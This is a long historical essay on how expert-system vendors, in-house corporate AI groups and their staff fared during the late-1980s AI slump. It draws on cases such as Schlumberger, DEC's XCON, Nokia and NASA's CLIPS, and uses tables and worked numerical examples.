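Inference also raised about $30 million of venture capital in at least eight rounds. It had raised $15 million by 1986, so roughly half of the money must have come later, when AI was out of fashion. That was enough to cover losses of nearly $2 million a year until it went public in 1995. Inference needed that time because consulting provided all of its profit from 1988 to 1990, and a new development tool in 1991 sold poorly before its call-center software succeeded. The investors also replaced its managers several times, with mixed results.

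Private customers may still have helped in another way. The call-center product came from a research group inside the consulting unit, which had noticed the interest in customer-service software. A firm that worked mostly for aerospace contractors would have been less likely to notice it.

Survival is weak evidence for Phillips's explanation, because all of the Gang of Four still existed in some form when she wrote in 1999. Unlike Inference, Teknowledge had made DARPA its main customer. The software company eGain bought Inference in 2000, while Brown told the museum meeting that Teknowledge lasted until it went bankrupt in 2013.

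## How in-house corporate AI groups were merged, cut or closed

Many of the AI vendors' customers were in-house AI groups, which did not have to find buyers or satisfy venture capitalists. But other managers could cut their budgets, and the groups needed other departments to use their programs.

The history of in-house AI groups is harder to trace than that of the vendors, because a corporation may break up a department without announcing it, whereas a public company that goes bankrupt leaves court papers. One of the best-documented cases is the oilfield services company Schlumberger, which merged its AI laboratories in 1989 and closed the resulting laboratory in 2003, much later than the usual account of a collapse around 1990 would suggest.

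### Sponsors, budgets and handovers

In-house AI groups generally began when a senior executive became interested in AI and funded it from a central budget. The group would then build a few demonstration systems. If these worked, a business unit or the MIS department had to take them over, connect them to its own computers and pay for their upkeep.

American Express budgeted for AI with unusual care. *AI at AmEx*, Harvey Newquist's late-1992 column in Dr. Dobb's, says the company's first AI project was K:Base, a Lisp system for getting good exchange rates on international transfers. K:Base tried to do too much, and the company abandoned it amid internal politics and complaints that the vendor had overpromised. In late 1984 Louis Gerstner, who ran the charge-card and travel division, set up a technology fund that would pay the whole cost of promising projects. Business units sent in about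 80 proposals, and the fund accepted five. The company expected about half of its projects to fail.

Some units treated the fund's money as if it were free, so American Express changed the terms. The fund now paid 40% of a project's cost, the unit proposing the project paid 40%, and a second unit with an interest in the result paid 20%. For a project that costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success, the table shows how much success must be worth to the proposing unit for that unit to expect a gain.

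| Who pays | Proposing unit's cost | Value of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central fund pays everything | $0 | anything above $0 |
| American Express's split | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Proposing unit pays everything | $1 million | $2 million |

A project is worthwhile for the company only if success is worth at least $2 million. When the fund paid for everything, a unit could gain from a project that the company should expect to lose money on. Under the split, success had to be worth at least $1.2 million to the two units together, so the fund still subsidised risky work, but by much less.

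Other departments usually wanted this sort of money for themselves. Newquist says that James Robinson, the chairman of American Express, protected the company's technology spending. A group that relied on one such champion was in danger when he retired. The engineer Bill Park includes this in a list of misfortunes in his satirical essay on corporate AI. The essay appeared in *AI Winter Refugees* (Faught and others, 1992), an online discussion that AI staff and researchers held over several weeks.

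Other contributors thought that most of the trouble came when AI groups handed over their systems. An employee of an unnamed large corporation wrote that the company had spent a lot of money on several prototypes, nearly all of which worked. But its managers were responsible for budgets, schedules and staff, and would not risk changing a process that already ran. The company abandoned the systems and blamed the technology. Rick Wojcik of Boeing described groups that won high praise for their work on an internal customer's problem, then found that the customer had never seriously meant to use the result. He partly blamed AI researchers, who he said did not always understand the work they were trying to improve.

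Kenneth Laws, who ran a newsletter for AI researchers, added that companies had given their new AI laboratories about three years to prove themselves. That is a short time if handing over a single program takes a year, as it did at DEC. These accounts all come from people in a shrinking job market, and none of these people counted cases.

### Schlumberger's AI laboratories

Schlumberger measures the rock around oil wells for the companies that drill them. In 1977 Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT and a member of Schlumberger's board, suggested to its chairman, Jean Riboud, that the company look into AI. *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger*, by Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum, who all worked there, describes what followed. Riboud became the sponsor, and in 1980 he told securities analysts in New York that AI was "as important for our future as the surge in oil exploration".

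The work began with a small team at the company's old research laboratory in Ridgefield, Connecticut. In 1978 the laboratory invited AI researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere to help it choose a problem. They considered machine learning, but the company had too little data and computers were too weak. They settled on an expert system for interpreting dipmeter measurements.

A dipmeter measures how well rock conducts electricity in several directions around a borehole. Interpreters use these measurements to find faults, buried deltas and other features that may indicate oil or gas. The Dipmeter Advisor imitated J. A. Gilreath, a renowned interpreter at Schlumberger. It went into commercial use in 1984, six years after the meeting, and the company eventually sold it as a service at 50 cents a foot, or $5,000 for a 10,000-foot well.

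In 1980 Schlumberger opened a larger AI laboratory in Palo Alto, California, as part of Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker it had bought. Peter Hart, the first director, left in 1983 to found Syntelligence, and Tenenbaum took over. In 1985 Schlumberger turned the laboratory into Schlumberger Palo Alto Research, which had three directors in four years. Its job was to develop technology for the company's businesses outside the oilfield, such as chip testing and computer-aided design.

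Smith and colleagues say in retrospect that AI was often only a small part of a finished system, sometimes as little as 10 percent of the work, and that few people understood this at the time. About half of the Dipmeter Advisor's code was for graphics. The researchers also had to write networking software so that their Xerox Lisp machines could exchange data with the company's VAX computers, and later translated the program into Common Lisp to run it on Sun workstations. The rules were of little use until other software could find good patterns in the raw measurements. For some clients, the most useful feature was scrolling through the measurements on a screen instead of unrolling paper charts.

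If AI is a tenth of the work on a product, doubling an AI laboratory's productivity shortens the project by only 5%. Ten AI specialists also create work for 90 other people, most of whom report to someone else. Schlumberger's researchers did much of the non-AI work themselves, which made the laboratories more useful but harder to tell apart from an ordinary software department.

Schlumberger's AI laboratories had few connections with its marketing staff or customers, while its researchers in other fields had strong ones. Managers were used to physical tools, and one senior executive said he could not see software, let alone how it worked. The distance between centres also made it harder to transfer technology, which the company normally did by moving people. The centres used incompatible computers, so programmers at the receiving end had to recreate the code.

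In 1989 Schlumberger merged the computing staff from Ridgefield with the Palo Alto laboratory to form the Schlumberger Laboratory for Computer Science in Austin, Texas, with a second team in Montrouge, France. Both cities already had product development centres, so the move brought researchers closer to the people who turned their work into products. AI became one of several subjects, alongside high-performance computing and three-dimensional modelling, and the laboratory also had to improve software quality throughout the company.

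In 1994 the company renamed the laboratory Schlumberger Austin Research and appointed a new director. In 2003 it closed the laboratory and the neighbouring development centre and moved their staff to its main American engineering centre in Houston. According to Smith and colleagues, the purpose was to integrate computing better into product development.

The original AI laboratories disappeared during the slump, but Schlumberger absorbed them gradually into its software work. Riboud, who had sponsored the research, died in 1985, and it continued for another 18 years. Smith directed the Palo Alto and Austin laboratories and Tenenbaum led the AI work in Palo Alto, so they have some reason to describe the changes kindly. But their remarks about customers and the small share of AI are more believable because they reflect poorly on their own laboratories.

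Other parts of Schlumberger took up AI. An engineering centre in Saint-Étienne, France, developed SlurryMinder, a system with over 700 rules that helped field engineers design cement mixtures for wells. In 1992, when AI was supposedly out of favour in industry, SlurryMinder won an award for applications in actual use.

### XCON and DEC's AI groups

DEC's customers could choose from tens of thousands of parts when ordering a computer. Some orders combined parts that did not work together, and others left out essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors checked every order and wrote assembly instructions, which held up production. Polit, a DEC employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the job had failed. XCON checked an order, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

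John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the program in 1980, with about 750 rules. The DEC engineers assigned to maintain it had little AI experience and did not know its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it on their own. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and a few years later it had 2,500. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of any expert system, because human experts keep learning and the program must be updated to match.

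DEC's products changed constantly, so XCON was expensive to maintain. Feigenbaum told the museum meeting that its upkeep cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. Around the same date, Time reported savings of $25 million a year without explaining the calculation. Even if the true figure was a fifth of that, XCON would have saved nearly twice what it cost to maintain.

XCON was an unusually favourable case, because DEC used it on almost every computer it sold. A program that saved $1 million a year and needed as much upkeep as XCON would have been a bad investment, however well it worked.

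After XCON, groups across DEC began to build expert systems. One program, XSEL, helped sales staff put an order together before XCON checked it. XCON's maintainers were too busy to maintain XSEL as well, so DEC had to train more people. DEC also formed a team of four AI professionals to build systems for other departments. It funded the team for two years, after which those departments were supposed to pay for it. The team produced two successful systems, one for chip design and one for diagnosing hardware faults, but Polit says this arrangement favoured quick projects over work that could support many later applications.

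Suppose, for example, that a general tool costs $1 million, has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, would be worth $500,000 to each of five departments. The company should build it, because the expected benefit is $1.25 million. But each department expects a benefit of only $250,000, so none of them will pay for the tool alone. The departments would have to agree to share the cost, or someone with a central budget would have to pay it.

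DEC responded by creating a central AI Technology Center with technical groups for engineering, manufacturing and customer service. A committee coordinated the company's AI work. To avoid repeating the trouble with XCON, DEC gave future maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Gathering the specialists in one place also let them share equipment and ideas, which mattered because DEC's departments had been competing for very few people.

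Polit wrote when the center was new, but the work continued for years. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, by members of DEC's expert-system team, reviews a decade of building configuration programs. It is unclear when the center ended. DEC's founder, Ken Olsen, resigned in 1992, and Compaq bought the company in 1998. DEC was in serious trouble by then for reasons that had little to do with AI, so a closure in those years would not show that the AI group had failed.

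### IBM, Du Pont and Nokia

In 1984 IBM put Herbert Schorr, a computer designer, in charge of a central program for AI projects across the company. He looked for what he called "the low-hanging fruit". His first system, DEFT, diagnosed faults in large disk drives. It did so well that IBM's chairman, John Akers, told him to promote expert systems throughout the company. Time reported that Schorr expected the number of systems in use, then 50, to double each year for the next few years.

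Du Pont, where chemists wrote their own rules on personal computers, spread expert systems much more widely. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises a later study of 130 Du Pont systems. Most were very small, and each had a single developer. Systems succeeded more often when they dealt with an important problem. The study did not find that managers' support made a difference, though a study of six systems at three companies did. Both results are plausible, because a chemist with a cheap shell does not need a large budget or anyone's permission.

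Du Pont had little to close if it lost interest in AI, but systems with one developer are fragile. If 15% of developers change jobs each year, 56% will have left their original jobs after five years.

Nokia's research centre set up an expert systems group in 1986 and later merged it into its Software Technology department. Nurminen and colleagues worked in the group and followed its eight main systems, all begun between 1986 and 1990.

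| System | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | designing boilers and other plants | moved to a separate company in 1989; still on sale in 2002 |
| RFT | designing radio circuits | pilot use only; its user interface survived in another product |
| Nokia Planner | planning projects | moved to a separate company in 1992, which merged with ICL in 1996 |
| CabCon | designing cables | mainly experimental use until 1996 |
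| DXCON | configuring telephone exchanges | in regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | diagnosing faults in radio links | in regular use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | finding technical documents | still part of Nokia's products in 2002 |
| MATIAS | assessing farm loans for a bank | went into regular use; possibly still in use in 2002 |

At least two of the group's systems were doing well more than ten years after the merger. But the researchers chose their most influential programs as examples, so the others probably did worse. The researchers also changed the successful systems a good deal. NICAD began in KEE on a Symbolics machine and ended up in C on ordinary computers. In Nokia Planner, users preferred moving tasks around on the screen to letting the program schedule them.

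RFT shows how a good demonstration could mislead a company. The researchers found it fairly easy to collect design rules from experienced engineers for a prototype, but extremely hard to keep those rules up to date. DXCON, by contrast, configured several hundred exchange deliveries. Nokia later stopped using it because the fixed-line exchange business had become less important.

### How many groups closed?

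The following table gives what is known about the end of each group. "Unclear" does not mean that the group survived.

| Company | Start | Merger or closure |
|---|---|---|
| Schlumberger | 1977 in Ridgefield, 1980 in Palo Alto | merged in 1989, closed in 2003 |
| Nokia | 1986 | merged into a software department, date unclear |
| DEC | around 1980 | brought together in one center, end unclear |
| IBM | 1984 | unclear |
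| Du Pont | by 1987 | unclear |
| American Express | 1984 | still active in 1992 |

Groups with written histories are a poor sample for judging how common closures were. People write histories of groups they are proud of, and rarely of groups that closed after two years with nothing to show.

Broader statements suggest that many groups closed or shrank. Gill writes that major companies had reduced or eliminated their commitment to expert systems, and Laws wrote in 1992 that new openings were rarer than closures and job cuts. But Roberto Desimone, of the research institute SRI, said in the same online discussion that he saw no widespread reduction in AI staff, only a shift to applied work. None of the three gives a count of closures or job cuts.

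Counting is even harder because a group that dropped "AI" from its name would look from outside as if it had closed. A British researcher in the discussion said that the national telecommunications company funding his work no longer allowed the term "AI" and used "Advanced Information Processing" instead. Another contributor advised AI groups to call themselves almost anything else.

### Most early systems were gone by 1992

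Gill's survey is better evidence because it followed individual systems instead of departments. Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, located an important subset of them through a telephone survey, and gathered details on each. Between 1987 and 1992, owners abandoned or stopped using most of these systems, while about a third continued to thrive. The study's abstract gives rough fractions instead of counts.

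A third of the systems survived for five years, which means that companies lost about 20% of their remaining systems each year (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The true loss among all projects was probably higher. Nurminen and colleagues point out that companies had initially reported these systems as successes, so prototypes that never worked are missing.

According to Gill, missed technical or economic objectives did not explain why so many systems were short-lived. The most important causes of disuse were managerial:

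- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep its developers;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

Park's satire illustrates the second and the fourth. A factory builds an expert system to diagnose faults in its only pretzel-bending machine. The company might then transfer the developer to another plant, leaving nobody who can repair the program. Or it might replace the electric machine with a gas-fired one, and the program's advice to the operator would still be to change the fuses.

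Gill's respondents may have preferred to blame management, since someone who had built or sponsored a system would probably rather say that priorities had changed than that the program had been a bad idea. Technical and managerial causes are also hard to separate. If rules are so tangled that only their author can change them, the system fails when that author leaves, but clearer rules would have made that less likely. Still, the accounts from DEC and Nokia agree with Gill that maintenance was a common weak point. Nurminen and colleagues also cite a study of one anonymous company in which too few resources for maintenance were a main cause of failure.

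### Why use could grow while most systems disappeared

Several sources suggest that corporate use of expert systems grew during these years. Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter estimated in January 1990 that several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use in the United States. It said corporate users had steadily increased their commitment over the previous three years. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later.

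These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies publish their successes, and papers that describe a system as operational are not usually followed by a report when it goes out of use a few years later. If the 440 systems had appeared evenly between 1986 and 1993, and companies had stopped using 20% of them each year, only about 230 would still have been in use in 1993, though that is far more than in 1986.

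The number of expert systems in use can grow despite heavy losses, as long as companies build new systems faster than they lose old ones. For example, a corporation that had 100 expert systems in 1987, lost 20% of its systems each year and added 60 new ones annually would have 140 after the first year.

| Year | Systems from 1987 still in use | All systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 100 | 100 |
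| 1988 | 80 | 140 |
| 1989 | 64 | 172 |
| 1990 | 51 | 198 |
| 1991 | 41 | 218 |
| 1992 | 33 | 234 |

A researcher who traced the systems of 1987 would find two-thirds of them gone, while the company's AI manager could truthfully report that use had more than doubled. Growth would slow as the total approached its limit of 300, where the company would lose 60 systems a year, as many as it built. If the company closed its AI group at the end of 1989 and built nothing more, only 88 systems would be left in 1992.

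Growth was also uneven between countries and kinds of company. In a survey for the British government's Alvey research program, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in use were relatively simple. They thought this simplicity could help correct executives' misconceptions about expert systems. But *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles. So the American growth figures, which come largely from vendors and enthusiastic users, probably do not hold for companies in general.

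### How MIS departments took over the work

If corporate use kept growing while some AI groups closed, someone else must have been building the systems. This was probably often the MIS department, which had at first been the main obstacle.

Feigenbaum told the museum meeting that the expert-system firms sold easily to research groups but hit a "giant wall" when they tried to reach the people who ran a corporation's computers. At the oil company Shell, he tried to move IntelliCorp's software from the research group into daily operations. The MIS manager replied that getting the chief executive's permission for the last new piece of software had been hard enough, and that Lisp was out of the question. Feigenbaum thought such managers feared for their jobs, because a failure of the main system could cost the company an enormous sum in one day.

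This caution was reasonable, because the MIS department would be blamed if an AI group's program brought down the payroll, but the AI group got the credit if the program was useful. According to Cutter Information Corp., most MIS staff were still sceptical at the start of 1990. But by then they could buy shells for their own mainframes, and companies had begun to look for systematic ways to teach ordinary programmers to build expert systems.

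Once programmers could do this, the case for a separate AI department weakened. If AI is only a tenth of a system, it is easier to teach AI to the people who already maintain the database, network and screens than to teach AI specialists everything else. In the 1992 discussion, Park wrote that some MIS departments saw the attention successful expert systems got and decided to build their own. Faster standard chips let them do this without Lisp machines, and they could hire programmers who knew C and Unix.

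American Express moved partly to ordinary computers. The Authorizer's Assistant had started on a Symbolics machine, but by 1992 the company also had the Credit Assistant, which ran on IBM workstations under Unix and helped staff review accounts for fraud. Dr. Dobb's reports that the Credit Assistant saved at least $1.4 million a year. The company still worked with Inference on it, so moving to ordinary computers did not necessarily mean giving up the specialists.

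Makers of conventional software could copy the technology too. Feigenbaum remembered some people from Oracle attending an all-day tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided they could put rules into their own database software and did not need the AI firms. He thinks they probably did add the rules.

Companies later called this sort of software "business rules". Harmon told the museum meeting that old expert-system vendors supplied it, and that Wells Fargo at one time had about 300 people working on its rules. But he said that the idea of every company running several expert systems had never worked out, and that there was demand only for parts of the technology. The business rules came almost entirely from manuals and written procedures, so nobody had to interview a specialist to get them.

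## Where the staff and their research went

Nobody seems to have compiled figures on what became of the people who lost or left AI jobs in these years. Symbolics, Teknowledge, LMI and Gold Hill together employed roughly 1,400 people at or near their peaks, and published accounts cover only a few of them, mostly founders and laboratory directors. Of the 13 AI veterans at one session of the museum meeting, at least nine had founded or co-founded a company.

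Histories are more likely to mention former employees who had distinguished careers, which makes the outcomes look better than they were. For example, if 20 of 1,000 former employees started a well-known company or won an award, and histories mentioned 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 980, a reader would find 25 careers, 60% of them distinguished, when the true share was 2%.

Smith and colleagues list 11 organisations, including Cisco and Netflix, that former staff of Schlumberger's research centres founded. The article's own authors founded six of the 11. They also count 13 fellows of the main American AI society among the former AI researchers, but they don't say how many researchers there were in total.

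The recorded careers can still show how people and ideas got out of a failing firm, though not how often they did.

### Teams that left together

LMI sold PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes, and in 1985 announced marketing agreements with two makers of factory controls, Honeywell and Leeds & Northrup. The PICON group left in the summer of 1986, about nine months before LMI filed for bankruptcy, and founded Gensym. Phillips says LMI was in no position to stop them.

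Gensym kept selling to the kind of customer the group already knew, and it did not have to build computers. By 1999 it had over 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, more than LMI had earned from Lisp machines in 1986. But investors valued the company at only about $20 million, or seven months' revenue, and its shares had lost three-quarters of their value since 1996.

In 1988 Weinreb left Symbolics with several co-workers to found Object Design. They had built Statice, a database for Lisp programs that stored a program's objects directly, so that programmers did not have to break them into tables. At Object Design they used that experience to make a similar database for C++ instead of Lisp, as C++ was becoming a mainstream language. Weinreb calls the company very successful, and it later became a division of Progress Software.

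Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT) grew out of Schlumberger's research on engineering design. Around 1985 Tenenbaum became interested in using the Internet for projects like the design of a Boeing 747, which involve thousands of people at hundreds of companies. His group and colleagues at Stanford treated each engineer or program as an "agent" working on a shared model of the product. When one agent changed the design, the system notified the affected agents, who could object or make their own changes. The idea came from Hearsay, a speech-understanding program whose parts communicated through a shared "blackboard".

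Late in 1988 Tenenbaum realised that companies could trade goods and services over the same sort of system. He founded EIT in 1990 with three others, and a marketing executive from Schlumberger's chip-testing division joined them. Smith and colleagues credit EIT with the first commercial transaction on the Internet, in 1992, and the first secure one on the Web, in 1993. Tenenbaum co-wrote their article, and what counts as a first depends a good deal on definitions. But the work clearly found users, as CommerceNet, an industry alliance he started in 1994, had over 800 corporate members at its peak.

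According to the article, he left because of the idea. Schlumberger's 1989 decision to merge the Palo Alto laboratory into a new one in Texas may also have contributed to his departure.

Another group at Palo Alto, under Andrew Witkin, worked on physics-based graphics. A program can animate cloth, for example, by dividing it into a grid of points, calculating how far the cloth is stretched or bent at each point, and moving the points accordingly many times a second. Schlumberger hoped to use such methods to reconstruct rock layers between wells and simulate how fluids flow through them, but the methods turned out to matter more for films.

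The group scattered, and only some of its members met again at Pixar. Witkin taught at Carnegie Mellon before joining the studio. Smith and colleagues oversimplify when they write that the entire team eventually ended up at Pixar and won two technical Academy Awards. One of the awards, for simulated cloth, went to John Platt and Demetri Terzopoulos, who spent most of their careers elsewhere, Platt at Microsoft and Terzopoulos at universities.

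### Individuals who moved

Sanjiv Sidhu left Texas Instruments' AI laboratory and in 1988 founded the company that became i2 Technologies. Its software planned factory production, working out, for instance, how a late delivery would affect every later step and the finished orders. Sidhu told a newspaper that computers had previously lacked the power for this. By 1998 i2, which sold its product as planning software, had revenue of $362 million, almost as much as Phillips gives for the whole AI industry in 1990.

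Doug Lenat moved before the slump, although he is often grouped with its survivors. In 1984 he left university teaching for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. There he began Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that programs could use. Expert systems contained no knowledge from outside their own fields, and Lenat hoped that Cyc would supply it.

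Lenat's group first expected Cyc to take ten years. In 1989 it still expected to finish in 1994. In 1999 Phillips reported an estimate that a consumer product would take another ten years. By 1993 several of the companies paying for Cyc were complaining about MCC's 300% overhead, which meant that a sponsor paid $4 for every $1 of research. MCC decided to end the project in 1994, and Lenat licensed the technology and started Cycorp. Apple, the drug company Glaxo and government agencies then paid for the work. Cyc was years behind schedule, but it survived because Lenat would not give it up and found new sponsors.

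Several Lisp specialists found good jobs outside the AI industry. Patrick Dussud, whom Weinreb describes as the leading Lisp programmer at Texas Instruments, later directed work on Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, the software that runs programs written in C#. Tom Knight of Symbolics was at the MIT laboratory when Phillips interviewed him in 1999. Rodney Brooks, one of Lucid's founders, later founded the robot maker iRobot.

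Some managers left AI. Phil Cooper, who founded Palladian, became a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Ward MacKenzie went from LMI to a division of the computer maker Data General. Noftsker says he retired early from Symbolics, in a biographical note reproduced by Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. He remembers the company having close to 1,000 employees. It is much harder to find out what laid-off technicians or sales assistants from Symbolics did next.

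### Gold Hill's buyout

Gold Hill's main product was a version of Lisp for personal computers. Its founders and investors had expected a large market, and the company grew to 85 people. When Lisp sales collapsed, Gold Hill nearly merged with an English AI firm. In March 1990 its venture capitalists pressed it to lay off 11 of the remaining 21 employees, and the three founders left.

A few of the staff then bought the company. Celia Wolf, the chief operating officer, became chief executive, and the new owners kept releasing new versions of Gold Hill's Lisp and its shell, GoldWorks. Phillips says the company began to make a profit, and it was still in business in 1999.

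The small firm could survive on a product that had not supported a larger one because it needed far fewer sales. Gold Hill's Lisp cost $495 when it came out in 1984, and the company sold over 6,000 copies in about two years, or roughly 3,000 a year. If an employee costs $60,000 a year, as in the earlier examples, ten people need sales of about 1,200 copies a year, well below that early rate. Eighty-five people need about 10,300, more than three times the rate. This is only a rough guide, since it leaves out income from GoldWorks and costs other than staff. The new owners also had no venture capitalists pressing them to grow.

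Franz, a Lisp company in California, had been small from the beginning. Fritz Kunze, one of its founders, told the museum meeting that he and a professor put in $500 each in 1984. Computer makers paid Franz to adapt Lisp to their machines, and Kunze charged whatever he needed to meet the payroll, sometimes $100,000. The research institute SRI arranged a $1.5 million investment in Franz to turn SRI's software into products, but who owned the software was unclear. Kunze left the money in the bank, where it earned $150,000 a year, and eventually bought back the investors' stake for 25 cents on the dollar.

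His figures may be unreliable, since he also says Symbolics went out of business in 1987 with revenue of $200 million, and both the year and the revenue are wrong. But Franz did outlast Lucid, which had raised $15 million. Phillips thinks Lucid might have survived as a small private firm with about $1.5 million a year in revenue. At Symbolics' revenue per employee, that would have paid for 13 people.

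The number of surviving companies is a poor measure of how many people kept their jobs. Phillips lists 13 AI firms and finds that only LMI and Palladian had disappeared completely by 1999. Gold Hill counts as a survivor, although nearly 90% of its staff had gone by the time of the buyout.

### Research that survived in print

Ideas could outlive a laboratory without anyone buying or rescuing them if the researchers had published them. In 1987 Michael Kass, Witkin and Terzopoulos published a method for finding the outline of an object in a picture, which they called "snakes" or active contour models. The user draws a rough curve near the outline. The program treats it as a chain of points v₁, v₂, … and moves them to make this sum as small as possible:

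E = Σ ( a·|vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁|² + b·|vᵢ₋₁ − 2vᵢ + vᵢ₊₁|² − c·edge(vᵢ) )

The first term penalises stretching and the second penalises bending. The third rewards points that lie where the brightness of the picture changes sharply. The constants a, b and c weight the three terms.

Suppose a point on the curve can move to either of two spots. The first has an edge reward of 10, but moving there would bend the curve sharply, for a penalty of 6. The second has an edge reward of 9 and a bending penalty of 2. The first adds −4 to the sum and the second adds −7, so the program picks the second, which gives the lower sum. This lets a snake pass over a stray speck or bridge a gap in a faint outline.

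Schlumberger used active contours to trace rock layers in seismic images. According to Smith and colleagues, the method was also used in photo-editing software such as Photoshop. Other programmers could use it because the paper explained how.

Description logics spread in much the same way. They are languages for defining concepts precisely enough for a program to work out how the concepts are related. For example, if someone defines a parent as a person with at least one child, and a grandparent as a person with at least one child who is a parent, the program can infer that every grandparent is a parent.

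At Fairchild and later at Schlumberger's Palo Alto laboratory, Ronald Brachman, Hector Levesque and Peter Patel-Schneider studied how much such a language could express before these inferences became too slow. If definitions may contain "or", for instance, a program may have to consider every combination of alternatives. Ten definitions with two alternatives each give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give over a million. A designer may therefore prefer a less expressive language if it means the program always returns an answer in a reasonable time.

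Their work at Schlumberger's laboratories was one of several sources for OWL, a language that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted for describing the content of web pages and databases. Smith and colleagues say that one version, OWL DL, descends directly from description logics. Many other researchers contributed in the intervening years.

### CLIPS, NASA's copy of ART

By 1984 the AI section at NASA's Johnson Space Center had built more than a dozen prototype expert systems, but few were in regular use. According to the CLIPS project's own history, this was because of Lisp, which was not available on many of NASA's computers, required expensive tools and hardware, and was hard to combine with other languages. Vendors had begun converting their shells to C, but the shells were still expensive and NASA would have had to wait for them.

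So the section wrote a shell in C and named it CLIPS. The prototype took a little over two months in the spring of 1985. Its rules looked very much like those of ART, Inference's shell, because NASA wanted to stay compatible with the systems it was already developing. Inference gave no help, and NASA did not see ART's source code.

NASA could do this so quickly partly because the central method was public. Charles Forgy of Carnegie Mellon had published the Rete algorithm, which finds the rules that apply to the current facts. Suppose a system has 500 rules with four conditions each, and 1,000 facts. Comparing every condition with every fact takes two million comparisons, repeated each time a rule changes the facts. Rete stores which conditions each fact has already met, so a new fact requires at most 2,000 comparisons with individual conditions, plus some work to combine the results.

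The prototype took two months to build, which supports Feigenbaum's view that the early firms overestimated how hard their shells were to copy. But NASA spent another year improving it before giving it to outside groups in the summer of 1986, and rewrote it completely in 1988.

Riley (1991), a paper by one of the main developers of CLIPS, reports that the program had over 3,300 users and that three commercial products were derived from it. Other developers could build on CLIPS because they had the source code. HOPL's *CLIPS*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, lists several descendants, including Jess, and says that CLIPS influenced ART-IM. If so, Inference drew on a copy of its own product when it developed ART-IM.

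NASA stopped working on CLIPS in 1996, and according to the CLIPS website, the program has been in the public domain since then. Gary Riley kept maintaining it on his own after leaving NASA, according to CLIPS's *About The Developer*. CLIPS never had to earn a profit, and when NASA stopped working on it, no creditor or new owner could withdraw it.

### Ideas absorbed into ordinary software

Some programs survived because a company adapted them to common computers or sold them to a new owner. Most of the examples below come from Smith and colleagues or Phillips, and the Symbolics example comes from Knowledge (XXG).

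| Work | Origin | Later use | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClass, a toolkit for representing knowledge | Schlumberger | Sun's programming tools for Lisp | translation into Common Lisp, then a licence |
| Crystal, for modelling oil reservoirs | Schlumberger | GeoFrame, in use for about two decades | rewriting in C and C++ |
| SciNapse, which wrote mathematical programs | Schlumberger | financial software for investment banks | a new company, SciComp |
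| Electric, for designing chips | Schlumberger | thousands of users | release as open-source software |
| Graphics and animation programs | Symbolics | sold by the Japanese company Nichimen | a new owner and a move to Franz's Lisp |
| Lisp for workstations | Lucid | sold by the British company Harlequin | a new owner, which hired three or four of the staff |
| Factory scheduling programs | Carnegie Group | part of i2's planning software | integration with a successful product |

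SciNapse moved furthest from its original purpose. A user gave it an equation and a numerical method, and it wrote a Fortran or C program to solve the equation. At Schlumberger it helped researchers model sound waves in and around oil wells. Banks use equations of the same general type to price options, so Elaine Kant, who had led the work, could sell the technology to the finance industry.

The software around the AI often outlasted the AI itself. When Schlumberger rebuilt Crystal as GeoFrame, it replaced the system's store of knowledge with an ordinary Oracle database, which could hold more data and was easier to maintain. The Dipmeter Advisor's interactive graphics stayed in use in later products long after better instruments had replaced the dipmeter.

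Lisp itself influenced languages that few people associate with AI. Automatic garbage collection, which Lisp programmers had relied on for decades, became normal in Java and C#. Weinreb has no doubt that Lisp strongly influenced Java and, through it, C#. He is not a neutral source, but Dussud's move to Microsoft is at least one direct link between a Lisp machine maker and the software behind C#.

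Rule engines mostly survived under other names. Neuron Data rewrote its shell, Nexpert, in C++ and by 1999 was selling "business rules" software for websites and automated telephone systems. Platinum Technology sold Aion's shell as a tool for developing business rules. Inference spun off Brightware to sell customer-service software and a later version of ART.

Former Stanford students founded Trilogy in 1990, and it generalized what XCON did for DEC. Its programs let sales staff put together valid orders for complicated products. Trilogy wrote them in C++ from the start and built in much of the knowledge its customers needed. Hewlett-Packard signed a $3.5 million contract, and by 1999 Trilogy had more than 800 employees. The founders didn't need to have worked at DEC, because XCON was famous and Feigenbaum was teaching the techniques at Stanford.

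### Genera without a Lisp machine

Symbolics' operating system, Genera, was harder to move because its programmers had written it for the company's own processors. Rewriting it for another chip would have been an enormous job, so Symbolics wrote an emulator, a program that carries out the Lisp processor's instructions one at a time on a different processor. The emulator ran on DEC's Alpha, which handled 64 bits at once and so had plenty of room for a Lisp machine's 32-bit number and its tag.

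Emulation is slow because the new processor needs several instructions to imitate one of the old processor's. If it needs 20, it has to be 20 times as fast to keep up. If processor speed doubles every two years, that speedup takes 2 × log₂(20), or about 8.6 years. This fits the history fairly well. Symbolics released its Ivory chip around 1988, and by 1999 Genera on an Alpha had caught up with it.

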